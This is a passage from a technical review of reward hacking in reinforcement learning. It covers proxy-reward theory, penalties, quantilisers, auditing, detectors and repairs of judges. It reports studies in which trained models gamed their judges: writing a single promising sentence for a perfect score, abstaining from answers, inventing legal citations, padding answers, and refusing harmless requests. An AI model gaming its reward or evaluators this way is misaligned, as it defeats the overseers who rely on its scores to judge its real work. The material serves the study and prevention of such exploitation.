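A policy can therefore achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the initial policy. It does so by very occasionally producing outputs whose reward the proxy enormously overestimates.

Suppose the judge's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs raises its average score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the original policy. If it instead produces errors above a million once in a million outputs, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.00003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, producing an error above 1,000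 once in a thousand outputs would require a divergence of about 500 nats.

If the true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting policy has almost the same true value. "Catastrophic" here therefore means that the policy gets a huge score with almost no improvement in true value, but it doesn't necessarily do any damage.

Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. If V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound: E[V] → ∞ as β → 0, where β is the weight on the penalty. Theorem 5 replaces the penalty with a threshold and keeps only outputs that score at least t. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

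E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞,

so the strictest selection does no better than none.

The paper measured the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random strings of tokens looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's on 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring inputs found one that scored about 1.9 above average, but the chatbot was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. These results suggest light tails, but both models are fairly small, and larger reward models may differ.

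Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that stricter selection will keep raising true value unless the errors are also independent of true value, and the paper acknowledges that they probably aren't in practice. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the judge scores outputs worth more than 1 or less than −1 exactly, but its errors on the rest average zero with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all of the very highest scores then go to outputs worth between −1 and 1, so as selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected outputs levels off at no more than 1. The paper suggests that errors depending on true value explain why the gold score fell in the 2022 experiments even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

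A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but models can still collapse. Egashira and colleagues' models did so even though their reward had no tail, because it came from a judge that only approves or rejects.

### Stopping early with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop optimising a proxy reward if the designer knows roughly how wrong it is. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action in each state. Average reward is a weighted sum of the list's entries, so the proxy and the true reward each define a direction in the space of such lists, and θ is the angle between them.

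Training at first moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction. As long as θ is below 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of what is possible and has to slide along it, and the slide can go downhill for the true reward. The rule is to stop as soon as

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × (steepest possible rate).

If the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is at most 30°, training stops once a step raises the proxy at less than half (sin 30°) of the steepest rate. Any slower step would lower at least one reward within 30° of the proxy, and that could be the true reward.

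Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small simulated environments, with 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them without the rule, and in none with it. Because the rule guards against every reward within the angle, it usually stops too soon, and it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the designer's limit. A designer could estimate the angle from expert judgements, which for a label corrector means buying gold labels.

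### Penalising where the agent ends up

The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies take in the same situation, but small differences in action can lead to very different situations over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward counts the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step is close to the base policy by this measure, but it lets the patient's glucose drift far out of the healthy range.

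They penalise the difference between occupancy measures instead, and replace KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average of

μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1,

where μ and μ₀ are the frequencies with which the new policy and the base policy take action a in state s. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often as the base policy, that event counts for ln 1,000, or 6.9, in the KL average and for 999 in the χ² average.

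Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

provided the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does. With r at 0.8, the true reward must have risen if the proxy gain exceeds 0.6√χ².

This penalty also blocks the heavy-tail trick, at least in the example above, because exploiting larger errors increases χ², whereas it decreases KL. Raising the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand gives a χ² of about 1,000, and targeting errors above a million instead gives about a million.

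The table gives the median true reward in four settings (higher is better). Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
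| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Either penalty prevented the disasters in the second row, and the difference between them is large only for glucose. For a chatbot that answers once, the visited states are the prompts, so penalising visits and penalising actions are equivalent, and only the switch to χ² matters. The same is true for a corrector that decides each label once. An agent like RLNLC, which revises a whole dataset over several steps, can drift as the insulin pump did.

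Each figure uses the penalty weight that worked best, and picking it required knowing the true reward. The method also needs a second network to estimate the frequency ratios during training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that the original version trained this network too little. The policies still reached some states that the base policy never visited, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Training the network longer greatly reduced this.

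Liu and colleagues also propose a more cautious objective, which maximises the policy's reward under the worst true reward that has an assumed correlation r with the proxy. Their policies did better in the worst case and stayed competitive on the actual true reward. However, they had to choose r, and they say there is no principled way to do so.

### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantiliser chooses at random among high-scoring options, as the quantilising agents did in Everitt and colleagues' grid experiment. In the form that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, it picks from the top fraction q of the starting policy's outputs. Since it only discards the other outputs and rescales the probabilities of those it keeps, no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and the divergence from the starting policy is ln(1/q).

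Suppose one output in a thousand is wrong but scores higher than all the correct ones. The highest-scoring of 1,000 samples will be a wrong output 63% of the time, because that is the chance of drawing at least one. A quantiliser with q at 1% samples from the top-scoring 1% of outputs, so it picks a wrong one 10% of the time. Applying the bound doesn't require knowing which outputs the judge overrates, only that they were rare to begin with.

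The method's major drawbacks are that it can only produce outputs the starting policy could produce, and that it draws about 1/q samples for each choice. Making q very small is also risky, because if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, the top fraction eventually consists of outputs with large errors and ordinary value (Theorem 5).

### When a less capable agent does better

All these methods restrict the agent because its reward is wrong. A designer might prefer to correct the reward, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that this can require an impossible amount of information when the agent is sufficiently capable.

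Marklund and colleagues study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. They compare two baselines. The first is the best that a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or the true reward. The second is the result of expertly maximising a reward unrelated to the true one, and in many settings it is far worse. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between the two baselines. In the running example with ten equally common classes, leaving the labels alone keeps 900 right, while perfectly optimising an unrelated reward would leave about 100 right.

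To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

D(v, u)/a

bits of information about the true reward. Here u is slightly above the second baseline, and a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs four billion bits, and since a comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, that means at least four billion comparisons. The division by a arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify good ones for a vast number of contingencies.

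Their second main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with a KL penalty that keeps it near the best uninformed policies. As long as those policies sometimes differ in true value, there is some proxy and some strength of optimisation with which the agent beats the uninformed baseline, however few bits the designer can supply. Under the first theorem's conditions, fully maximising the same proxy would lead to catastrophe, so limiting the agent's capability gives a better result. The law guarantees that a suitable proxy and strength exist, but doesn't identify them.

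The first theorem relies on the strong assumptions that each outcome's true reward is independent of the other outcomes' rewards and of which outcomes the agent can reach. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that the number of bits would still be huge. The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that feedback while the agent works could reduce the designer's burden.

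A label corrector that can only change labels badly violates the independence assumption. Two labellings that differ in one item have almost the same true reward, so what a judge learns about one item applies to every labelling that contains it. Specifying the true labels of all 1,000 items takes only about 3,300 bits. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that can also act outside the dataset, for example by changing the software that scores it.

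## How can one tell that the reward is being exploited?

A rising proxy reward does not show whether the corrector is fixing more labels or exploiting its judge's errors more often. The direct way to find out is to repeatedly get gold labels for a random sample of the corrector's current outputs throughout training, and plot the true reward beside the proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures exploitation as the gap between training reward and an independent measure of quality, and reports that tracking this gap during training catches declines that end-of-run scores miss.

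### How many outputs to check

If a share p of the approved changes is wrong, an audit of n approvals finds np wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Among 100 approvals, a 5% error rate gives about 5 ± 2 errors and a 15% rate about 15 ± 4. An audit with 100 gold labels can therefore detect a tripling of the error rate, but not a small rise. Telling 5% from 7% takes about 1,100 labels per audit for the difference to be twice its standard error.

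Serious exploitation is usually easier to see than that. The corrector that learned to mislabel 45 faded scans gets about 140 approvals, 45 of them for wrong changes, so an audit of 100 approvals would find about 32 errors. The sample has to come from the corrector's current output, because the judge still approves only 5% of all possible wrong changes and a fixed test set would not show the problem. An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that every approval is correct. If 3% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 100 will still contain no errors about 5% of the time.

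### Auditing only the disagreements

As with the mislabelled faxes, an audit that uses gold labels only on the items the corrector changed misses every mistake that the corrector and the labeller share. Suppose the labeller makes 100 mistakes, and the corrector fixes 70 and shares the other 30. An audit of all 70 changes finds no errors, even though 30 remain.

A random sample of 200 of the 930 labels that the corrector left alone would contain six or seven of the 30 shared mistakes, which scales up to an estimate of about 30 wrong labels, give or take 10. A designer can still check a larger share of the changed labels than of the unchanged ones, as long as the designer samples each group at random and weights each group's results by its size.

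Measuring the share of correct outputs only among those approved can also mislead. To compare two training runs, a designer needs the share of correct outputs among everything the agents produced. In Zhang's experiment with weak program tests, about 82% of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones, but only about 50% of all the programs passed both.

### Why accuracy measured before training says little

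A judge's accuracy depends on which model made the mistakes. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models solved problems with known answers and then checked one another's solutions without seeing those answers. One large model, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it approved every correct solution from Qwen3-32B, its Youden's index on that model's solutions would be just 0.17.

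The weaker models' mistakes were often easy to see, for example when a solution contradicted itself. Stronger models tended to make an early error and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions read like good ones. Judging was also less accurate on harder problems, but mainly for correct solutions. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results, and on hard problems their own solution was more often wrong, so they rejected correct work.

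Zhou and colleagues compared different models but trained none. The best evidence from training comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. Three stronger models served as a reference panel and had no influence on training.

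Before training, the weaker of two training judges wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its medical verdicts, according to the majority of a three-member panel. Every 25 steps during training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

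Unlike the 10.3%, these percentages cover only newly earned credit, so they show what training is currently teaching. An outside medical benchmark confirmed the damage. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest on it at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward was still close to its peak.

The judge made much the same kinds of mistake throughout training. In about a third of the cases, it accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion, and in another third, it credited the answer with something it didn't contain. Most of the rest were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that lacked the required claim. An early audit could have identified all these weaknesses, but couldn't have predicted how often the model would come to exploit them.

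### A record of one failure

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, logged both rewards throughout a run in which the proxy was bad by design. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and told it to end each response with a line giving its answer. The proxy reward was

1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length,

with each feature measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at three either way. Nothing in it depended on the answer. The true reward, which they recorded but did not train on, was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

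The proxy reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 questions kept out of training, the results were:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right answers, when it gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
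| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The loss of accuracy comes entirely from missing answers. The 65.7% is based on only about 35 responses, so it is weak evidence that the model could still do the task.

Sahoo and Shenk call the result strategic abstention, meaning that the model learned to avoid committing itself to an answer, but they acknowledge that it may simply have run out of room. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, while the software cut every response off at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Responses grew from 136 tokens near the start to an average of 250 in the second half of training, and the answer had to come last. Under either explanation, the model was exploiting a reward that favored length and gave no credit for answering. Testing it again with a higher limit would show which explanation is right.

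The true reward fell only slightly during the collapse, because giving no answer earns almost the same average score as guessing at random. Before training, 50% of outputs were right and 40% were wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of about 0.04. The average reward therefore fell by only about 0.06 while the share of right answers fell by 43 percentage points. An audit needs to count both right outputs and outputs that give no usable answer.

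Such a count would have revealed the exploitation early. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through training. At step 45, the KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01 nats, so only an extremely tight limit on divergence would have prevented the drop.

Two simpler detectors failed. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score for how lawyerly a response looks, but it depended almost entirely on length. It rose to 0.98 out of 1 and stayed there, whatever the response contained. They also checked whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names their program extracted from the trained model's responses passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. A detector built from the same features as the reward will saturate along with it. The study used one model and one random seed,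 so the exact figures may not hold for other models or seeds.

### Searching for what the judge overrates

Gold labels are more useful when they cover the outputs most likely to expose a fault. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an early method for finding those outputs before deployment. A program uses a learned model of the environment to generate the behaviour that the reward model would score highest, and a person labels it. If the behaviour is bad, the label corrects the reward model, and the search starts again. The person also labels generated behaviour on which several reward models disagree, behaviour with very low predicted reward, and behaviour unlike anything already labelled.

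In a simple navigation task, the resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one, whereas agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. The main results came from simulated users, whose judgements are always correct. The search also has to produce behaviour realistic enough for a person to interpret, but requiring realism may keep it from reaching the strange cases where the reward model is wrong.

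For a label corrector, the equivalent is to buy gold labels for the changes the judge scores highest. But a judge can pass a search for high-scoring errors and still fail in training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for short strings of tokens that would raise the scores of faulty mathematical solutions. Adding 100 tokens raised the average score given by one judge, Skywork-1.5B, from 0.24 to 0.95. Another judge, based on Qwen, looked robust because even the best string of that length lowered its average score from 0.66 to 0.44.

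A policy trained on the Qwen judge's scores nevertheless reached a perfect reward within 100 training steps while getting no answers right. It had learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. The judge gives a solution the score of its worst step, so adding text to a faulty solution can't hide the fault. But the policy could leave out every step that might be wrong, which the search had never tried.

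### Testing the judge before training

Zhang's static audit takes 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counts how many pass the weak tests but fail the extended ones. The rank correlation between this count and the false approvals during training was 0.80. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false approvals, compared with 2.1% on the others.

The audit missed some hard tasks. In each of the three model families Zhang tested, false approvals later accounted for more than half of the rewards on one task that had passed the audit. The untrained models had passed the weak tests on those tasks only one to four times in 16 attempts, too few to show a leak. The audit also predicts only where false approvals will occur, not whether they will do harm. Zhang found no measurable harm from them in that experiment.

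Xin tested answer-checking programs without having anyone label their verdicts. A separate program rewrote correct answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Across 307,420 verdicts, the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites, and most of the failures in two of them came from trivial changes such as a trailing full stop. Xin also tested for false approvals by changing answers so that they had to be wrong, and found the off-by-one error this way. The method finds only the kinds of error that someone has thought to write a transformation for.

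### Changing the wording

Tiwari and colleagues' rephrasing test needs no gold labels either. The Skywork judge gave the untrained policy's solutions an average score of 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641. After another model reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, their average fell to 0.472. This drop of 0.169 is the part of the gain from training that came from style, 43% of the total.

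The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but this is weak evidence of better reasoning, since the policy's accuracy on its training problems never rose above about 4%. Rephrasing can expose rewards for wording, but it leaves bad arguments intact, and a judge that overrates a bad argument will usually overrate a paraphrase of it too. The test also has to use the trained policy's outputs, because rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores of a larger Skywork judge by only 0.02 on average.

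### Disagreement and other automatic signals

Disagreement among judges is a reasonable guide to which outputs should get gold labels. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which most of the outputs the judges disagreed on turned out to be wrong. But checking only for disagreement misses mistakes that all the judges share, as on the 29 items where Kohli's nine judges all gave the same wrong label.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a judge. They generate answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how probable the same answers are without it. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to give those answers without the rubric. In each of four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop training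 early. The measure can't reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't mention, because it only compares the policy's behavior with and without the rubric.

Language models can also read the outputs and look for cheating. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted eight biases in judges and built such a detector in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The detector had no information about the judge, but according to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six runs in which a policy had exploited a bias. Detectors do less well on single outputs. On artificial examples of cheating by coding agents, comparing ten attempts raised a detector's F1 score from 0.45 to 0.63, but on cheats that depended on meaning, the score was never above 0.4.

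### Recovering the objective from behaviour

If training has taught a policy to pursue something other than the true reward, its behaviour should show what that is. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates what the training rewarded by comparing a model's responses before and after reinforcement learning. It trains a network to pick out the one response from the trained model in a set with four from the original. The score that the network learns to assign to responses is the estimate. In tests where the real reward was known, rankings by the estimate and by the real reward had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.89.

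They then split this score into a sum of separate features, such as hedging or restating the question, and look for features that are unusually strong in a set of known exploits. The combined strength of those features is the detector. Its quality is the chance that it ranks a random exploit above a random honest response, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Type of exploitation | Proxy reward as detector | Simple rule | IR³ |
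|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial reward with a known gap | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

At 0.86, the detector still ranks about one pair in seven in the wrong order. It works only after training has finished, and it needs roughly 100 to 500 known exploits of the kind it is meant to detect. A designer who has those already knows that something is wrong, so the method is better suited to measuring how far a known problem has spread than to discovering a new one.

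### When better scores prove nothing

Even when true reward rises, the designer may be wrong to credit the judge. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they used correct rewards. A random reward has a Youden's index of zero, so according to the theory of random errors, the model should have learned nothing from it.

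Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for the gain. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, the part of the algorithm that limits how much one update can change the probability of an output. They argue that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, and that this model's habit of reasoning in code happens to work well. Another group blames contamination, because the model seems to have memorised many of the MATH-500 problems and because only correct rewards gave stable gains on a fresh benchmark. A third group calculates that the clipping effect is too small to matter and finds gains in models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the gain to the strength of the starting model.

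The dispute is still open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Contamination would readily explain why the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. It would not as easily explain gains in other model families, although Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse in Shao and colleagues' own tests. More than one explanation may be true.

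The practical remedy is the same whoever is right. Gupta and Joshi recommend repeating the training with random rewards and with a reward for format alone, using more than one model family, and testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected. For a label corrector, the designer could shuffle the judge's verdicts among the changes, so that the corrector earns the same number of points but at random. If the labels improve as much as before, the judge's verdicts can't be the cause. Heidari and colleagues included no such control when they tested RLNLC.

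### Errors that every check shares

All these comparisons need a reference that is right where the judge is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so it could catch wrong verdicts but not criteria missing from the rubrics. With the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Gupta and Joshi report that judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, relevant and concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content.

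A policy can also fool the gold judge, as the policies trained against reasoning judges did. The plot that should expose the exploitation then appears to show success. Mahmoud and colleagues' three panel members came from different companies, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The panel members agreed with human graders only about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

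People make shared mistakes too. If the staff who supply the gold labels learned their categories from the archive that lists every fax as a letter, they will approve all 40 mislabelled faxes, even if the audit is perfectly random.

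## Does repairing the labeller or its judge solve the problem?

If an audit finds that a corrector is exploiting its judge, the designer can label the outputs that the judge wrongly rewarded, retrain the judge on them, and train the corrector again. If the labeller is also the judge, the same retraining repairs both. This works only if the new labels correct the judge's underlying error and the next corrector doesn't find another weakness.

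### Robots that fooled a success classifier

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used a version of this loop to train a robot arm from camera images. For each task, they gave the system 80 pictures of the finished result, such as a mug on a coaster. A classifier learned to estimate the probability that an image showed success, and the robot's reward was the logarithm of that probability.

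A robot can exploit a fixed classifier by moving to positions unlike any in the training images, where the classifier may wrongly estimate a high chance of success. Singh and colleagues tried two repairs. The first treats every image the robot produces as a failure and keeps retraining the classifier to distinguish these images from the user's examples. Exploits then soon stop earning reward, but the robot's real successes are also labelled as failures.

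The second repair is to ask a person at regular intervals whether an image shows success. Of the images collected since the last query, the system picks the one that the classifier rated most likely to show success. Choosing the images the classifier was least sure about worked less well. The robot is trained to get high scores, so the errors it exploits occur among the highest-scoring images.

The table gives success rates over ten trials on a real robot.

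| Task | Fixed classifier | Robot's images as failures | Human queries | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The person answered only 25 to 75 queries per task, while the robot took 6,200 to 25,000 steps. When both repairs were in use, a "no" answer added nothing, because the image already counted as a failure. The queries therefore helped only by adding new examples of success.

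### Removing a hack without teaching the goal

A small computer game called "Humans" shows what is missing when a repair uses only failures. Figures enter from the left, and the player has to get them past blocks and off the right side of the screen. One command makes the leading figure drill through the block in front of it. Another makes the figure explode, which clears some blocks but kills the figure and anyone nearby. A yellow bar at the top grows with each rescue, and a large frowning face appears after each explosion to warn the player.

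The game's designer trained a reward model on recordings of human play, using the ten frames before and after each rescue. Its accuracy on held-out examples was close to perfect, but it had mostly learned to recognise the growing yellow bar. The held-out examples couldn't reveal this mistake because in normal play the bar grows exactly when a figure escapes. But the frowning face covered the bar with a large patch of yellow, which the reward model scored higher than a rescue. An agent trained on this reward kept pressing the explode button and killed everyone.

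The designer then automated the search for the error. The program collected the highest-scoring frames from the agent's play and from the human recordings, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier learned to do this in its first pass through the data, but took longer to learn to tell frames in levels 0–9 from frames in levels 10–19. The agent's highest-scoring frames therefore looked more different from the human's than the two sets of levels looked from each other. This doesn't prove that the agent was exploiting an error, since it might have found a better way to play.

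To repair the reward model, the program added the agent's high-scoring frames to the training data as examples that deserve no reward. An agent trained on the new reward model pressed the drill button continually, which is close to the best strategy. The classifier could no longer easily distinguish this agent's high-scoring frames from the human ones.

After the repair, the agent behaved well, but the reward model still hadn't learned to recognise a rescue. Another programmer reran the code and tested the model on two kinds of altered frame: one where the bar grew but nobody escaped, and one where a figure escaped but the bar didn't grow. The model's response to bar growth alone was 0.578 before the repair and 0.597 after it. Its response to a rescue without bar growth stayed near zero. Adding more of the agent's frames, up to 720, made no difference.

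The programmer suggested that this was because the negative examples came from real play, where no rescue happens without the bar moving. These examples could teach the model not to reward certain sights, but they could not show it a rescue that it undervalued. The programmer therefore took frames of real rescues, redrew them with the bar frozen, and labelled them as successes. Adding as few as 40 of these frames raised the model's response above zero for rescues without the bar. Its response to the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191, even though no frame of that kind had been labelled as a failure. Presumably this was because the escaping figure was now the only thing that all the positive examples had in common.

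This is a toy game and a single replication, but a label corrector could easily have the same problem. Suppose every invoice in the judge's training data carries one company's logo, and the judge learns to approve the label "invoice" for any page with that logo. The corrector starts relabelling the company's letters as invoices. If the designer adds those letters to the training data as negative examples, the judge learns to reject the label for them. But it still rejects the label for invoices without the logo, and a corrector that loses points for rejections will stop proposing it for those pages. The judge's remaining mistake then never appears among the corrector's changes, so retraining the judge on those changes can't fix it.

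Removing the logo from some known invoices while keeping their labels would help, but the designer has to suspect the logo already. Labelling a random sample of all the pages, including those the corrector left alone, takes more work but doesn't require the designer to guess the flaw in advance.

### Retraining the judge round after round

Chatbot developers commonly repeat the loop several times, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers and training a new reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of four such rounds. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and, in place of human raters, a gold model with seven billion. Each round covered 1,000 instructions.

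Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds as the reward models agreed better with the gold model. In most versions of the procedure, the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version.

The choice of training data mattered most. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far led to much better policies than the alternatives, such as training only on the latest comparisons. This is probably because training only on new data leaves out examples of earlier exploits, so a policy can return to them. Keeping all the comparisons means each round of reward-model training takes more compute than the last.

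Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Repairing a label corrector's judge may therefore not be enough if training continues from the old corrector, which has already learned to exploit the judge's errors.

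As with an audit, any mistake that the judge shares with the source of the gold labels survives every round.

### Hardening a judge against attack

A designer can search for exploits before the policy finds them and train the judge to reject them. Li, Wu and Liu tried this after the experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed into outputs with no content. They searched for short strings that made the judge approve wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge on those strings. According to Gupta and Joshi, the mean number of false approvals during training fell from 655 to 42 across ten runs, and the median fell from 168 to 40. The fine-tuned judges prevented all eight collapses that false approvals had caused on two datasets.

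A new search still found strings that the hardened judges approved between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The policies in these runs didn't find them, but a stronger policy or a longer run might.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search with reinforcement learning. They train an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores badly. Once an answer passes the first test, the attacker's reward is

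R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is usually above 1. The attacks fooled three leading reward models more than 80% of the time. Some of the answers they overrated had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

Bukharin and colleagues repaired reward models without new human labels. They paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer, marked the ordinary answer as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired models for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

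The attack is designed to find answers on which the two models disagree. With λ at 2, an answer that scores 3 with the target and −1 with the second model gives the attacker a reward of 5, while an answer that both models wrongly score at 3 gives it −3. The search therefore steers away from mistakes the models share. Its failure after two rounds doesn't show that these shared mistakes are gone.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports that reward models produce better policies after being attacked and retrained. These policies stayed closer to the starting model than policies trained on the original reward model did. A language-model judge also preferred their answers, though it might share some of the reward models' mistakes.

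### Repairing tests

If the judge is a set of software tests, the designer can fix individual tests. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 leakiest test suites in Zhang's study removes about half of the false approvals of wrong programs. In Thaman's benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, tightening the environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks completed.

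Repaired rewards can also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct answers. An audit by Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to close loopholes were defective and rejected the correct reference program. A repair process that checked each change by running it did better, fixing 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

Some repairs change what the judge checks. Helff and colleagues studied logic puzzles in which models were supposed to infer a general rule but learned to list each example's label instead. The original checker tested only whether the labels were correct. A checker that also used structurally identical versions of the puzzles kept the proxy reward close to the true reward, because a list of labels doesn't carry over to new examples as a rule does. This repair works well because someone had understood the exploit, but it doesn't prevent other exploits.

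### Combining several judges

A designer who can't find the faults in one judge may combine several. Averaging their scores dilutes an error that only one judge makes. Pessimistic scoring uses the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty that grows with disagreement. If three judges score an output 5, 1 and 1, the average is 2.3 and the minimum is 1.

In "Humans", agents trained on the lower of the original and repaired reward models' scores saved nearly everyone. Training on an equal mix of the two scores gave unstable results, because one model rewarded explosions and the other rewarded rescues. Giving the original model twice the weight of the repaired one was disastrous.

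When judges can only approve or reject, pessimism also refuses more right changes. Suppose three judges make independent random errors at the running example's rates, and a change earns a point only if all three approve it. The chance of approving a wrong change falls from 5% to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance of refusing a right one rises from 5% to 14%. The 1 in 8,000 figure can be far too low if the errors aren't independent. For example, if all three judges misread the same 45 faded scans, they all approve a wrong change to any of those scans.

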